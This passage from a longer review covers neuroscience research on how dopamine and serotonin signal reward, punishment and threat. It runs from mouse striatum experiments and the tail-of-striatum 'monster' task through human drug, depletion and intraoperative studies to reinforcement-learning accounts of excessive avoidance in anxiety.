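In slices of brain tissue, dopamine made the go cells fire more and the no-go cells fire less. Serotonin did not significantly change the go cells, but it excited the no-go cells, and drugs that block the 2A and 2C receptors eliminated this effect. These cells are usually silent in a slice, so the experimenters used other drugs to make them fire. They therefore checked the result in live mice by infusing the accumbens with escitalopram, an antidepressant that raises serotonin. A marker of recent activity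 then appeared mainly in no-go cells, whereas in mice given salt water it appeared mainly in go cells.

The last experiment used cocaine, which raises both dopamine and serotonin. The experimenters disabled the 2C receptor in either the go cells or the no-go cells, then gave the mice a dose too small to produce much of a preference for the place where they received it. Mice without the receptor in their no-go cells developed a stronger preference than controls, but mice without it in their go cells did not.

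A dip in dopamine and a rise in serotonin therefore shift a no-go cell's firing in the same direction. This gives opponency a physical basis, but it also makes it impossible to tell from the cell's firing which chemical changed. At this point in the circuit, the brain appears to merge the two signals rather than track reward and harm separately.

The two chemicals can oppose each other in this way even if neither controls the other's release. In *Striatal dopamine and serotonin release operate largely in parallel*, Chaudun and colleagues used light to stimulate either dopamine or serotonin neurons in mice while measuring the other chemical in the striatum. Stimulating dopamine neurons released no detectable serotonin. Stimulating serotonin neurons produced very small fluctuations in dopamine in time with the light pulses.

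Even the slight response may not have come from stimulating the neurons. A reviewer pointed out that bright red light can travel through the brain to the retina, so the mice may have responded to seeing a flashing light. The standard check is to repeat the experiment in mice whose neurons lack the light-sensitive protein, but Chaudun and colleagues could not get approval for it under animal-welfare rules. Their result is compatible with the Stanford findings and suggests that any opposition in the striatum arises mostly in the cells that receive both chemicals.

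### What serotonin neurons signal

*Serotonergic neurons signal reward and punishment on multiple timescales* (2015) tested whether serotonin neurons fire most when an animal expects something bad, as they should if they predict punishment. It used cues for reward, punishment and nothing. Across 23 neurons, firing was highest during the reward cue and lowest during the punishment cue. But many serotonin neurons also fire when a punishment arrives, which has led some researchers to propose that they signal surprise, or the importance of an event whether it is good or bad.

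Harkin, Grossman and colleagues (2023), in *Serotonin predictively encodes value*, offer a way to reconcile these findings, which they later published in *Nature*. They propose that serotonin neurons signal the expected discounted future reward, the same V that a critic estimates. The complication is that these neurons adapt strongly, so that when their input changes they respond sharply at first and then settle down. In the model, the firing rate f is

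f = (1 + A)V − Au

or zero if that comes out negative. Here u is a running average of the neuron's own recent firing, and A is the strength of adaptation, which they set at 3.

Suppose V has been steady at 2 for some time. Then u is also 2, and so is the firing rate. If a cue for food raises V to 3, the rate jumps to 4 × 3 − 3 × 2 = 6, then falls to 3 as u rises to 3. When the animal eats the food, there is less reward left to expect. If V immediately drops back to 2, the formula gives 4 × 2 − 3 × 3 = −1, so the neuron briefly stops firing before it returns to its resting rate of 2.

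Punishment has the opposite effect. If it lowers V from 2 to 1, the neuron falls silent and then settles at a rate of 1. The end of the punishment is an improvement, as it was for Solomon and Corbit's dogs, so V returns to 2 and the rate jumps to 8 − 3 = 5. An experimenter who counted spikes around a brief air puff would find extra firing and might conclude that the neuron responds to punishment, although the burst comes from the relief when the puff ends.

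The same model explains why serotonin neurons respond more strongly to rewards when they are unexpected, but not to punishments. When a cue comes before a reward, most of the jump in value happens at the cue, and the neuron has adapted by the time the reward arrives. Without a cue, the whole jump happens at the reward. The burst after a punishment depends on the punishment ending, so a warning changes it little.

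Harkin and colleagues tested the theory on recordings from 37 serotonin neurons in five mice. The mice smelled an odour and, two seconds later, sometimes got a drop of water. The chance of water changed every 20 to 70 trials. In eight neurons, firing varied significantly with how many of the last five trials had brought water, whereas chance alone would produce about two such neurons. Seven neurons had a clear burst at the odour, and all seven tended to fire more after a run of rewards.

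Firing rose only slightly as the average reward over five trials rose from a half to one. The increase was about 0.1 spikes a second per neuron, compared with a typical background of about 2.5. Harkin and colleagues had predicted an increase of about 0.05, because these neurons seem to average rewards over hundreds of trials. Their model also predicted the pattern of firing within a trial better than the other models did. It explained 75 per cent of the variation in trials held out from fitting, while the next best model, a surprise signal with adaptation added, explained 64 per cent.

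These mice received water or nothing, never a punishment. The evidence for the account of punishment is therefore weaker than the evidence for the account of reward, because it comes from simulations that resemble earlier recordings. Most of the 37 neurons showed no clear relationship with reward. They might average over periods too long for the experiment to detect, or they might do something else. Harkin and colleagues acknowledge that their model has trouble explaining why some serotonin neurons fire in response to cues for punishment or fire more for small rewards than for large ones.

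In the recordings, background firing of serotonin neurons was higher in sessions with more reward. The 2002 model predicted this slow signal, but the later theory, in which slow serotonin tracks punishment, did not. However, of the seven main findings that Harkin and colleagues list, the 2002 model explains only this one and the activation of serotonin neurons by punishment. It wrongly implies that rewards and cues for reward should reduce the firing of these neurons.

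Slow changes are also hard to interpret. A follow-up from the same group, *Extracting Value Coding Features from Individual Serotonin Neurons*, found that the activity of individual neurons reflected rewards from roughly the last hundred trials, or 10 to 20 minutes. A mouse also drinks a lot of water in that time, so a neuron that tracks thirst would look much like one that tracks value. Reviewers of the study agreed that the data could not clearly separate the two.

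In *A prospective code for value in the serotonin system*, Harkin, Grossman and colleagues (2025) suggest that serotonin neurons signal mainly changes in value because this saves energy. These neurons have unusually long and branching axons, so each spike takes a lot of energy, and sending mainly the changes takes fewer spikes than sending the full value all the time. The cells that receive serotonin respond slowly, so they could in effect add the changes back up.

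The theory may also explain the main Stanford finding, the fall in serotonin that Cardozo Pinto and colleagues measured. It predicts that serotonin neurons will fire less while an animal consumes a reward, simply because the anticipation is over. The fall therefore need not mean that these neurons signal the opposite of reward. It could still matter for learning, as the Stanford experiments indicate, if cells in the accumbens respond to it.

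Neither account fits every part of the brain. *Striatal Serotonin Release Signals Reward Value* reports that serotonin release in the dorsomedial striatum, an area above the accumbens, begins to rise about two seconds before a mouse consumes a reward, and that larger rewards release more of it during consumption. The same event can therefore lower serotonin in one part of the striatum and raise it in another.

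Stimulation experiments raise further doubts that serotonin signals punishment. If it did, mice should avoid anything that activates their serotonin neurons. In *Motor thalamus supports striatum-driven reinforcement*, one genetically modified line of mice worked to stimulate these neurons, while another did not, and earlier studies also had conflicting results. Some of the variation may come from which part of the dorsal raphe the light reached. When stimulation is rewarding, it seems to work by exciting dopamine neurons.

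### Dopamine that promotes avoidance

The clearest evidence for a separate threat system comes from the dopamine neurons that supply the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part. These neurons respond to new and intense stimuli, such as loud noises, but not reliably to reward. Menegas and colleagues reported in 2018 that mice without these neurons were worse at avoiding unpleasant things but still chose normally between rewards. The mice reacted normally to an air puff at first, which suggests that the neurons help mice learn avoidance rather than produce the initial reaction. *Corticonigral projections recruit substantia nigra pars lateralis dopaminergic neurons* summarises evidence that, conversely, stimulating these neurons' axons in the tail makes mice avoid new objects.

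*Dopamine in the tail of the striatum facilitates avoidance in threat–reward conflicts* (Tsutsui-Kimura, Tian and colleagues, 2025) studied how the system handles a conflict between getting water and avoiding danger. A thirsty mouse waited in a small, dim shelter. When the door opened, it could walk 40 centimetres to a water spout. A "monster", an 18-centimetre dinosaur mask on a motorised rack, stood at the far end. Once the mouse was 30 centimetres from the door, the monster lunged back and forth with a very loud roar until the mouse returned to the shelter. The monster never touched or hurt the mice.

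All 24 mice set off the monster at their first encounter, and most then fled without reaching the water. In later trials on the first day, they increasingly turned back before the monster moved. After seeing it charge, mice also avoided a motionless monster the next day. Over several days, the mice got more water, mainly because fewer of them fled once the monster started moving. But they still went home afterwards faster than in sessions without a monster, which suggests that they had learned to tolerate the threat rather than forgotten it.

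Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when the monster charged but not when the mice drank water. The neighbouring dorsolateral striatum showed the opposite pattern. Mice with larger dopamine responses in the tail avoided the monster more often, and individual mice were more likely to avoid it on trials when their response was larger. A big monster caused a larger response and more avoidance than a small one.

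To test whether the dopamine caused the avoidance, the experimenters destroyed the neurons that supply it in six mice. When there was no monster, these mice collected water as well as six control mice did. When the monster appeared, they kept collecting water, even on the first trial. They still returned to the shelter quickly, so they had probably noticed it. In another experiment, a drug that slowed the removal of dopamine from the tail of the striatum made mice avoid a small monster that most untreated mice ignored.

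Losing the threat signal helped the mice in this experiment because the monster was harmless and they missed a drink each time they retreated. The same loss would be disastrous for a mouse that lived among cats. The normal mice avoided the monster more than they needed to, although they couldn't have known this on the first day.

The dopamine threat signal in these mice responded to the size and suddenness of a possible danger. It looks a little like the output of a cost critic, but a cost critic learns from harm that has happened, and these mice were never harmed. A mouse that could learn only from real harm would have very few chances to learn about predators. But because the signal responds to intensity, the mouse also flees from loud things that can't hurt it.

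### How avoidance fades

Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues also destroyed the go and no-go cells in the tail, one type at a time. Mice without go cells avoided the monster much less, starting on the first day. Mice without no-go cells behaved normally at first but, unlike controls, did not improve over the following days. So the go cells in the tail promote retreat, and the no-go cells there help the mouse overcome it later.

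This arrangement lets a mouse become bolder without losing its memory of the threat. The go cells could keep a record that the monster is alarming while the no-go cells increasingly counteract its effect. If the no-go cells fail, a mouse that starts with ordinary caution will stay cautious for too long. The lesion had this effect, so excessive avoidance can develop without unusually strong initial fear.

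Drug experiments support this account of the balance. After destroying the dopamine supply, the experimenters restored avoidance by activating either D1 receptors, which excites the go cells, or D2 receptors, which inhibits the no-go cells. With a high dose of the D2 drug, the mice did not become bolder over several days. When the experimenters used light to stimulate the tail's dopamine axons during a sound and flashing light, the go cells responded more strongly, and the response was still strong when they retested the mice. Stimulating the axons alone had no such effect.

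In normal mice, the dopamine response to the monster shrank over the sessions. This could be because the charge became less surprising, because the mice learned that it did them no harm, or both. The mice's growing boldness might also have caused the smaller response, rather than the other way around.

Tsutsui-Kimura's laboratory later addressed that question in an experiment with a punishment that the mice actually felt. Hokkaido University's *Beyond threat lies the reward* describes how one odour came before water, another before a puff of air, and a third before nothing. The mice first learned to blink at the odour that predicted the puff. With repetition they blinked less and began to lick earlier in anticipation of the water. Dopamine in the tail faded over the same period. When the experimenters used light to keep it from fading, the mice took longer to get used to the puff and sought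 the water less effectively.

The threat system can interfere with learning about reward even when threat and reward have separate cues, because the two systems share one body and limited attention. An animal bracing for a puff of air has less time to look for water.

### Separate circuits, shared chemicals

Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues conclude that the striatum represents value and threat along two separate axes. They consider several ways the two could combine to produce a choice. The brain might convert the threat into a negative value and add it to the other values, which would leave the animal with a single score at the moment of choice. It might keep the two apart and weigh them differently depending on the situation. Or the tail of the striatum might override whatever the rest of the brain is doing, which is plausible because it receives visual and auditory signals early and its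 output reaches areas that can trigger flight directly. Their experiments don't show which of these possibilities is correct.

The separation is also one-sided. Green, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Dopamine in the ventral and tail of striatum*, used a similar monster task and destroyed the dopamine neurons that supply the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens. The mice became worse at pursuing distant rewards, as a standard theory of dopamine predicts. They also became worse at avoiding the monster, about as much as mice without dopamine in the tail. Damage to the tail's supply can impair avoidance and spare reward-seeking, but damage to the ventral supply impairs both. These results are good evidence for a circuit that specialises in threat, but no evidence for one that deals only with reward.

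Recordings suggest a reason. Dopamine in the ventral striatum tracked how fast the mouse was moving towards its goal, whether that was the water or the shelter. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum tracked how close the monster was and which way the mouse was facing relative to it. The ventral response to approaching the shelter fits Boureau and Dayan's suggestion that safety acts as a reward. The two systems seem to differ less by good and bad than by whether the animal is heading for a goal or reacting to something in front of it.

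The same type of cell can also have opposite effects in different parts of the striatum. No-go cells in the tail help mice overcome a threat, but *Striatopallidal neurons control avoidance behavior in exploratory tasks* found that stimulating no-go cells in the dorsomedial striatum increased mice's avoidance of open spaces, and inhibiting them reduced it. Both results are consistent with no-go cells opposing whatever their own part of the striatum promotes, which is retreat in the tail and usually approach elsewhere.

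Researchers also cannot tell from a rise in dopamine or serotonin what kind of event caused it. The review *Dopaminergic circuits underlying associative aversive learning* describes dopamine inputs to the ventral part of the accumbens that respond to unpleasant events, the cues that predict them, and rewards. *Serotonergic control of valence processing in amygdalo-striaterminalis circuits* reports that activating serotonin axons in the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, an area involved in anxiety, during a stimulus made it easier to distinguish good from bad in neural activity. Activating them in the closely connected central amygdala made the distinction harder. Animals do have partly separate circuits for approach and avoidance, but both use dopamine, and serotonin's effect depends on where it is released and which cells receive it.

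## Experiments on punishment and inhibition in people

Because experimenters can't put optical fibres into the brains of healthy volunteers, they mostly change people's dopamine and serotonin with pills or special drinks, which affect the whole brain for hours. A few teams have measured the chemicals directly during brain surgery. These methods are cruder than those available for mice, but people will work through tasks that separate punishment from inhibition.

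### Four kinds of trial

The most useful of these tasks separately varies whether the person should act and whether the outcome at stake is good or bad (its valence). Guitart-Masip, Economides and colleagues (2013), in *Differential, but not opponent, effects of l-DOPA and citalopram on action learning*, gave a version of it to 90 healthy adults. Each trial began with one of four abstract pictures. A circle then appeared on one side of the screen, and the person could press a button to show which side it was on, or do nothing. With one picture, pressing usually won £1, and with another, doing nothing did. With the other two, the person could lose £1, but could usually avoid the loss by pressing for one picture and doing nothing for the other. Participants had to learn these rules by trial and error, over 60 trials with each picture. The right choice led to the better outcome 80 per cent of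 the time, and the wrong choice 20 per cent.

People pressed correctly on 94 per cent of trials when they could win by pressing, but on 82 per cent when pressing avoided a loss. They held back correctly on 79 per cent of trials when this avoided a loss, but on only 54 per cent when it won money. The hardest of the four combinations was therefore holding back to win a reward, as a hunter does when keeping still while prey approaches. Boureau and Dayan's two-axis account predicts this pattern, because the prospect of reward prompts action and the prospect of punishment suppresses it.

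People also tended to press too readily, perhaps because they had just practised on 20 trials that required a press. Pressing to avoid a loss was therefore slightly easier than holding back to avoid one. The effect of valence appears only when comparing conditions that require the same response.

Guitart-Masip and colleagues fitted several learning models to the choices. In the best one, each response has a strength:

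strength of pressing = Q(press) + b + πV

strength of holding back = Q(hold)

The instrumental part is Q, what the person has learned about the results of each response. The bias b favours pressing regardless of the picture. The Pavlovian part consists of V, the value of the picture itself, and π, which sets how strongly that value pushes the person towards or away from pressing.

For the typical participant, a £1 win counted as about 12.6 units, b was about 1.1 and π about 0.27. If such a person wins on half of the trials with the picture that rewards holding back, V is about 6.3, which adds 1.7 to the strength of pressing. The bias adds another 1.1, so Q(hold) has to exceed Q(press) by 2.8 before the person holds back more often than not. If the person improves and wins 80 per cent of the time, V rises to about 10 and adds 2.7 instead of 1.7, so success at holding back strengthens the urge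 to press.

The best model also used separate sensitivities for reward and punishment, so that losing £1 could matter more or less than failing to win £1. This improved the fit, but it isn't good evidence for two learning systems. Each picture could lead only to wins or only to losses, so a single critic that weighted wins and losses differently would fit just as well as split critics.

### A pill for each chemical

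Before the task, a third of the participants took levodopa (L-DOPA), which the brain converts into dopamine. Another third took citalopram, an antidepressant that slows the removal of serotonin, and the rest took a placebo. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew who had taken what. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

| | Press to win | Press to avoid loss | Hold back to win | Hold back to avoid loss |
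|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 96 | 78 | 54 | 86 |
| Levodopa | 92 | 84 | 65 | 77 |
| Citalopram | 94 | 84 | 43 | 75 |

Levodopa and citalopram affected different parts of behaviour, whereas they should push the same part in opposite directions if dopamine and serotonin work against each other. Levodopa reduced π, so what was at stake had less influence on whether people pressed. Citalopram increased b, so people pressed more regardless of what was at stake. The two drug groups differed clearly from each other only when people had to hold back to win.

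The levodopa result was surprising because most earlier work suggested that more dopamine would strengthen the link between reward and action. Guitart-Masip and colleagues suggest that the drug may have helped the prefrontal cortex override Pavlovian impulses, but they did not scan participants' brains to check.

The citalopram result is harder to interpret. If serotonin helps people hold back, as Soubrié proposed, a drug that raises it should make them press less. But a single dose of citalopram may lower the total serotonin reaching the cortex, possibly because serotonin neurons react to the build-up by releasing less. The result would support Soubrié's proposal if this happened and count against it otherwise. The experiment is decent evidence that the two pills have different effects, but much weaker evidence about what the two chemicals do.

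### Lowering and raising serotonin

Acute tryptophan depletion is intended to lower serotonin in the brain. The brain makes serotonin from tryptophan, which the body can get only from food. People drink a mixture that contains other amino acids but no tryptophan, and for several hours their brains make less serotonin.

Crockett, Clark and Robbins (2009), in *Reconciling the role of serotonin in behavioral inhibition and aversion*, used this method to separate punishment from inhibition. After a placebo, people responded more slowly in punishment conditions than in reward conditions. After depletion, this slowing disappeared, with the largest reductions in people whose tryptophan had fallen furthest. Depletion didn't make people worse at stopping themselves in general, and they still adjusted their choices to avoid the larger punishment. Like the rats on diazepam, the volunteers apparently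 still knew about the bad outcome but no longer slowed down because of it.

In this experiment, serotonin affected the inhibition that punishment causes, but not punishment alone or inhibition alone. Cools and colleagues' theory predicts this kind of link. A follow-up by the same laboratory, which Guitart-Masip and colleagues discuss, suggests that the slowing is a Pavlovian response to predicted punishment.

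Gaber, Dingerkus and colleagues (2015), a team that included Crockett, tried to reproduce the result in *Studying the effects of dietary body weight-adjusted acute tryptophan depletion*. Twenty-four adults looked at boards of 25 coloured squares and pressed a button if a target colour was in the majority. In some blocks, correct answers earned 10 points or 1 point, depending on the response, and errors had no penalty. In others, errors lost participants 10 points or 1 point, and correct answers earned nothing. Everyone did the task twice, once after the depletion drink and once after a similar drink with tryptophan added.

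Depletion did not change the effect of punishment on speed. But the prospect of punishment hadn't slowed people after the control drink either, so there was no slowing for depletion to remove. One likely reason is that the points were not worth money, unlike in the original experiment. The study is therefore more a failure to recreate the starting conditions than a refutation of the original finding.

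Depleted volunteers were also faster overall (503 milliseconds against 559) and made slightly fewer errors. However, three hours after people took the control drink, the tryptophan in their blood was almost seven times its starting level, so the experiment compared people who had less tryptophan than usual with people who had far more.

Other depletion studies suggest that serotonin does more than slow people down. *Tryptophan depletion disinhibits punishment but not reward prediction* (Robinson, Cools and Sahakian, 2011) describes an earlier finding that depleted people became better at predicting punishment but not reward. If serotonin carried the prediction of punishment, they should have become worse at it. In *Serotonin depletion impairs both Pavlovian and instrumental reversal learning in healthy humans*, Kanen and colleagues (2021) switched the rules partway through two experiments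 with 97 volunteers in total. Depleted people were slower to change which actions they chose to gain rewards or avoid punishments. They were also slower to shift their sweating response from a picture that had predicted an electric shock to one that now did. Serotonin may help people revise what they have learned.

In *Direct serotonin release in humans shapes aversive learning and inhibition* (2024), Colwell, Tagomori and colleagues used one of the few drugs that raise serotonin without the ambiguity of citalopram. It makes neurons release serotonin directly. According to the University of Oxford, 26 people took the drug and 27 were controls. People on the drug were better at holding back, and were more cautious when the task included unpleasant emotional material. This fits the results of Crockett and colleagues, who found that people slowed less when their serotonin was depleted.

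According to a conference abstract of the same study, people on the drug made fewer of the best choices when learning to avoid losses, and losses influenced them less. This was unexpected, because if serotonin teaches people about punishment, more of it should have had the opposite effect. The simplest reading of the study's two results is that extra serotonin makes people both more restrained and less sensitive to bad outcomes, which is hard to explain with any theory that gives serotonin a single role in an aversive system.

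### A hundred studies together

Most of these experiments are small, and their results often conflict. *Dopamine and serotonin differentially associated with reward and punishment processes in humans* (Mkrtchian, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) combines 68 studies of dopamine and 39 of serotonin, all placebo-controlled and in healthy volunteers. It measures each effect in standard deviations, so results from different tasks can be compared.

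Raising dopamine improved reward learning or sensitivity by 0.26 standard deviations and increased how fast or hard people worked for rewards by 0.32. It had no clear effect on how people responded to punishment. Raising serotonin improved punishment learning or sensitivity by 0.32 and had no clear effect on reward learning. An effect of 0.32 is modest. The average person with raised serotonin would score higher than roughly 63 per cent of people on placebo. In six studies that tested the same people with and without the drug or diet, raising serotonin also strengthened Pavlovian reactions to punishment by 0.36.

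This is the best human evidence that dopamine and serotonin have different roles in learning about reward and punishment, but those roles partly overlap. Both chemicals made people more willing to accept delay or effort for a larger reward. When Mkrtchian and colleagues pooled all the punishment measures, serotonin's effect was uncertain, and its plausible range overlapped with dopamine's. Few studies had tested the two chemicals side by side.

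The dopamine result also depends on how low doses are classified. Low doses of some dopamine drugs seem to act mainly on receptors that regulate dopamine release, and so have the opposite of their usual effect. Mkrtchian and colleagues therefore counted some drugs that normally block dopamine as raising it, and vice versa. When they classified every drug by its usual action instead, the link between dopamine and reward learning became negligible.

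The few studies that fitted learning models suggest why the results for punishment are confusing. Serotonin seemed to make people learn faster from punishment but reduce their sensitivity to it, meaning how much each punishment counted. The reduced sensitivity matches the weaker influence of losses in the experiment by Colwell and colleagues. In principle, the learning rate determines how quickly an estimate settles, and sensitivity determines the value it settles at. Lan and Browning (2022), in *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us*, caution that the two produce similar behaviour and are hard to separate in small datasets.

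### Measurements during surgery

Some patients with movement disorders stay awake while surgeons implant electrodes deep in their brains. With the patients' consent, researchers can insert a fine carbon fibre along the same path, vary its voltage rapidly and record the resulting current. Dopamine and serotonin change the current in slightly different ways, so a statistical model trained on known laboratory mixtures can estimate the level of each ten times a second.

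Moran, Kishida and colleagues (2018), in *The Protective Action Encoding of Serotonin Transients in the Human Brain*, measured serotonin in the striatum of 14 people with Parkinson's disease. The patients played an investment game based on real stock markets. On each turn they chose how many of their points to invest, from none to all, then saw whether the market had risen or fallen.

When patients had invested at least 60 per cent, serotonin was higher after a worse result than expected than after a better one, the opposite of the usual dopamine signal. When they had invested half or less, serotonin was higher after a better result than expected. For someone who has invested little, a rising market is in a sense bad news, because it means a missed gain. In both cases, most of the difference came from serotonin falling after good news, much as it fell in the Stanford mice when they received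 a reward.

Serotonin also correlated with patients' next decisions. When they cut their investment after a bad result, serotonin had tended to rise if the investment was large and fall if it was already small. Moran and colleagues interpret this as a protective signal that makes people more likely to retreat from big risks, but not so far that they miss gains. The correlation for these decisions was 0.3. Serotonin's correlations with the size of the prediction error were only about 0.07, so the error accounted for around half a per cent of the trial-to-trial variation in serotonin.

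Two newer studies measured dopamine and serotonin together while patients played the ultimatum game. In this game, another player proposes how to split $20, and if the patient rejects the split, neither player gets anything. In *Dopamine and serotonin in human substantia nigra track social context* (2024), Batten, Bang and colleagues recorded from four people with Parkinson's disease, in two operations each. The fibre was in the substantia nigra pars reticulata, which carries signals out of the striatum and its neighbours. Dopamine rose when an offer was better than the one before, as a prediction error would. Serotonin rose with the size of the current offer, which looks more like Harkin and colleagues' value signal than a punishment signal.

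Hartle, Kishida and colleagues (2025), in *Caudate serotonin signaling during social exchange distinguishes essential tremor and Parkinson's disease*, measured dopamine and serotonin in the caudate, a part of the striatum. In six people with essential tremor, which causes shaking during movement, dopamine was higher and serotonin was lower when offers beat expectations than when they disappointed. This is the clearest sign of opponency in human recordings so far. In twelve people with Parkinson's disease, neither chemical showed a significant pattern.

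Parkinson's disease kills dopamine neurons and also reduces serotonin in the caudate, while essential tremor seems to leave both systems largely intact. The tremor patients are therefore probably a better guide to healthy brains, but there were only six of them, and each received 30 offers. The Parkinson's result seems to conflict with the earlier study by Moran and colleagues, which detected a serotonin signal in the striatum of Parkinson's patients. The games differed, however, and patients could lose points only in the investment game. In the ultimatum game, the worst outcome was a poor offer, which is more a disappointing reward than a punishment.

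Surgeons choose where the electrode goes for medical reasons, so researchers can't compare many areas in one person. The researchers also observe the chemicals without changing them, so these recordings can show that serotonin falls when an offer pleases someone, but not that the fall affects what the person learns.

### Fitting reward and punishment separately

Kenneth Kishida, who helped to make several of these recordings, has also worked with colleagues on a model called valence-partitioned reinforcement learning. It is a version of split critics. One critic treats every loss as zero and learns only from gains, and the other treats every gain as zero and learns only from the size of losses:

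δ⁺ = max(r, 0) + γV⁺(s′) − V⁺(s)

δ⁻ = max(−r, 0) + γV⁻(s′) − V⁻(s)

In the model, the person chooses according to V⁺ − V⁻. The model can therefore fit behaviour better than a single critic only if V⁺ and V⁻ are learned differently, as with the rat's two critics.

Brain recordings offer a more direct test, because the models predict different errors. When someone expects to lose £1 and loses nothing, a single critic produces a positive error, as if the person had won something. In the partitioned model, the reward error is zero and the punishment error is negative.

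In *Subsecond fluctuations in extracellular dopamine encode reward and punishment prediction errors in humans*, Sands, Kishida and colleagues (2023) applied the model to dopamine in the striatum of surgical patients who were learning from gains and losses. Dopamine reflected both reward and punishment prediction errors, but at different times after the outcome. This supports separate calculations for reward and punishment but weakens the idea that each has its own chemical. The mouse experiments also weaken that idea, since dopamine in the tail of the striatum signals threats.

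### Conflict and the hippocampus

None of these tasks tests the behavioural inhibition system very well, because people faced little conflict between a reward and a threat at once. Gray and McNaughton placed much of that system in the hippocampus, which lies deep in the temporal lobe and is better known for its role in memory. Damage to the lower part of the hippocampus makes rodents less cautious.

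In *Human hippocampus arbitrates approach-avoidance conflict* (2014), Dominik Bach and colleagues had people play a computer game in which they could collect tokens but risked an attack by a virtual predator. People became more cautious as the threat rose, staying away from the tokens and slowing down. Brain scans showed that activity in the front of the hippocampus, which corresponds to the lower part in rodents, varied with the level of threat. Patients with damage largely confined to the hippocampus were less cautious at every threat level.

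The patients' behaviour is stronger evidence than the scans, because hippocampal activity during caution doesn't show that the hippocampus causes the caution. Their behaviour suggests that the human hippocampus contributes to restraint when reward and danger come together, as Gray and McNaughton's theory requires. But a more dangerous predator increases both the threat and the conflict, so the result doesn't show which of them the hippocampus responds to. To separate them, an experimenter would have to vary the reward while keeping the danger the same. If the hippocampus detects conflict, a more tempting token should then increase its activity.

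## How avoidance becomes excessive in anxiety and chronic pain

Caution often persists after a danger has gone. People with social phobia turn down invitations to harmless gatherings, and some people with back pain avoid bending long after the injury has healed. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms for this excessive avoidance, and most of them would work just as well in a learner with a single critic as in one with separate critics for reward and harm.

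### The puzzle of avoidance

Early learning theorists had trouble explaining even ordinary avoidance. In a typical experiment, a light comes on, and a dog gets a shock soon afterwards unless it jumps over a barrier. Most things a dog does are not followed by a shock, so it was unclear why the absence of a shock should reinforce jumping in particular. Behaviourists were also unwilling to explain an action by an event that had not happened.

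*Avoidance learning* (Krypotos, Effting and colleagues, 2015) describes how Orval Mowrer's two-factor theory, from the 1940s, tried to explain this in two steps. First, the dog learns to fear the light through Pavlovian conditioning. Then it learns, through instrumental conditioning, that jumping takes it away from the light or turns the light off, and the drop in fear rewards the jump. In this theory, avoiding the shock is only a by-product.

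Mowrer's theory also influenced exposure therapy, in which patients repeatedly face what they fear. Therapists often keep patients in the situation until their fear has fallen, because leaving while it is high might reward escape. But in the studies Krypotos and colleagues review, patients improved about as much whether their fear was high or low when they left.

Experiments with dogs gave theorists a stronger reason to doubt Mowrer's theory. Richard Solomon and his colleagues trained dogs to jump when a buzzer warned of a shock, then played the buzzer repeatedly without shocks, which normally reduces fear. If fear was driving the jumps, the dogs should have stopped, but they kept jumping long after the shocks had ended. Rats can also learn to avoid shocks that come at fixed intervals with no warning. A defender of Mowrer could reply that the passing of time serves as the warning, but that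 wouldn't explain why the dogs kept jumping.

The actor-critic design keeps Mowrer's two steps and explains why the dogs kept jumping. *Safety out of control* describes how the critic learns that the warning predicts harm, and the actor then learns from the positive prediction error when the harm doesn't arrive. If the critic values the buzzer at −10 and the far side of the barrier at 0, the first successful jump produces an error of 0 − (−10) = 10, ignoring the discount. With a learning rate of 0.1, the buzzer's value rises to −9 and the actor's preference for jumping goes up by 1. The next jump produces an error of 9 and adds 0.9 to the preference. As the jumps continue, the buzzer's value approaches 0 and the preference approaches 10. The fear fades, but the habit remains because no jump has produced a negative error that would weaken it.

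The habit can survive even if jumping is tiring. If each jump carries an effort penalty of 0.5, the critic learns to predict that penalty, the errors again shrink to zero, and the preference settles at 9.5. The dog would now do better to stay where it is, but it will learn this only if it does so several times. One ordinary critic is therefore enough to produce excessive avoidance.

Still, *Safety out of control* identifies two gaps in actor-critic accounts. First, they largely ignore innate defences. Squirrel monkeys on a restraining leash tended to pull at it when shocked, and they kept pulling even when experimenters made each pull bring the next shock sooner. Second, the accounts don't capture how animals behave differently when they think a threat is beyond their control. Dogs that had received inescapable shocks in one place were slow to try escaping in another, where escape was possible.

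Krypotos and colleagues also found that people can acquire a tendency to avoid without being rewarded for it. Volunteers learned that one shape predicted a shock and another did not. The experimenters then removed the shock electrodes, so there was no shock to prevent, and asked the volunteers to make symbolic approach or avoidance responses to the shapes. The volunteers were faster at avoiding the shape that had predicted the shock and approaching the other one than at doing the reverse.

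### Punishment that counts for too much

A learner avoids too much if it overweights bad outcomes. If a pellet is worth 10 and a shock is worth −8, crossing the grid is worth 2. But a rat that gives every shock 1.5 times its actual weight values the crossing at −2 and stays where it is.

*Approach-avoidance reinforcement learning as a translational and computational model of anxiety-related avoidance* reports a test of this idea with 372 people online, using a task adapted from animal experiments. People who felt more anxious during the task avoided the choices associated with punishment, even when this lowered their total reward. According to the fitted model, they were more sensitive to punishment relative to reward. A second sample of 627 people gave the same result, so it is probably real. However, the experimenters did not test a clinical sample, and they measured anxiety without changing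 it, so they can't say whether it caused the sensitivity.

In *Modeling Avoidance in Mood and Anxiety Disorders Using Reinforcement Learning*, Mkrtchian, Aylward and colleagues (2017) tested 101 people, some healthy and some with mood or anxiety disorders, on a task that required either acting or holding back under the threat of unpredictable shocks. The patients showed a stronger Pavlovian tendency to hold back when a bad outcome was possible. Their avoidance may therefore come partly from a reflex, and not only from how bad they judge the outcome to be.

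Learners can also react too quickly to punishment. *Computational perspectives on human fear and anxiety* describes a meta-analysis of 27 studies with more than 3,000 participants, which used simulated behaviour to make results from different tasks comparable. People with anxiety or depression learned faster from punishment and slower from reward than healthy people. In an earlier experiment, where each action could bring both a reward and a punishment, patients differed from healthy people only in learning faster about punishment.

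The meta-analysis is the broadest evidence available on the question, but pooling anxiety with depression seriously limits it, because we can't tell which condition is associated with which change. Lan and Browning's warning about serotonin studies also applies, since faster learning and greater sensitivity look much alike in small datasets. *Model-based prioritization for acquiring protection*, however, found no significant relationship between anxiety scores and differences in learning rate between tasks. Anxiety scores were significantly related to how much people relied on planning in each task, but explained only about 2 per cent of the variation.

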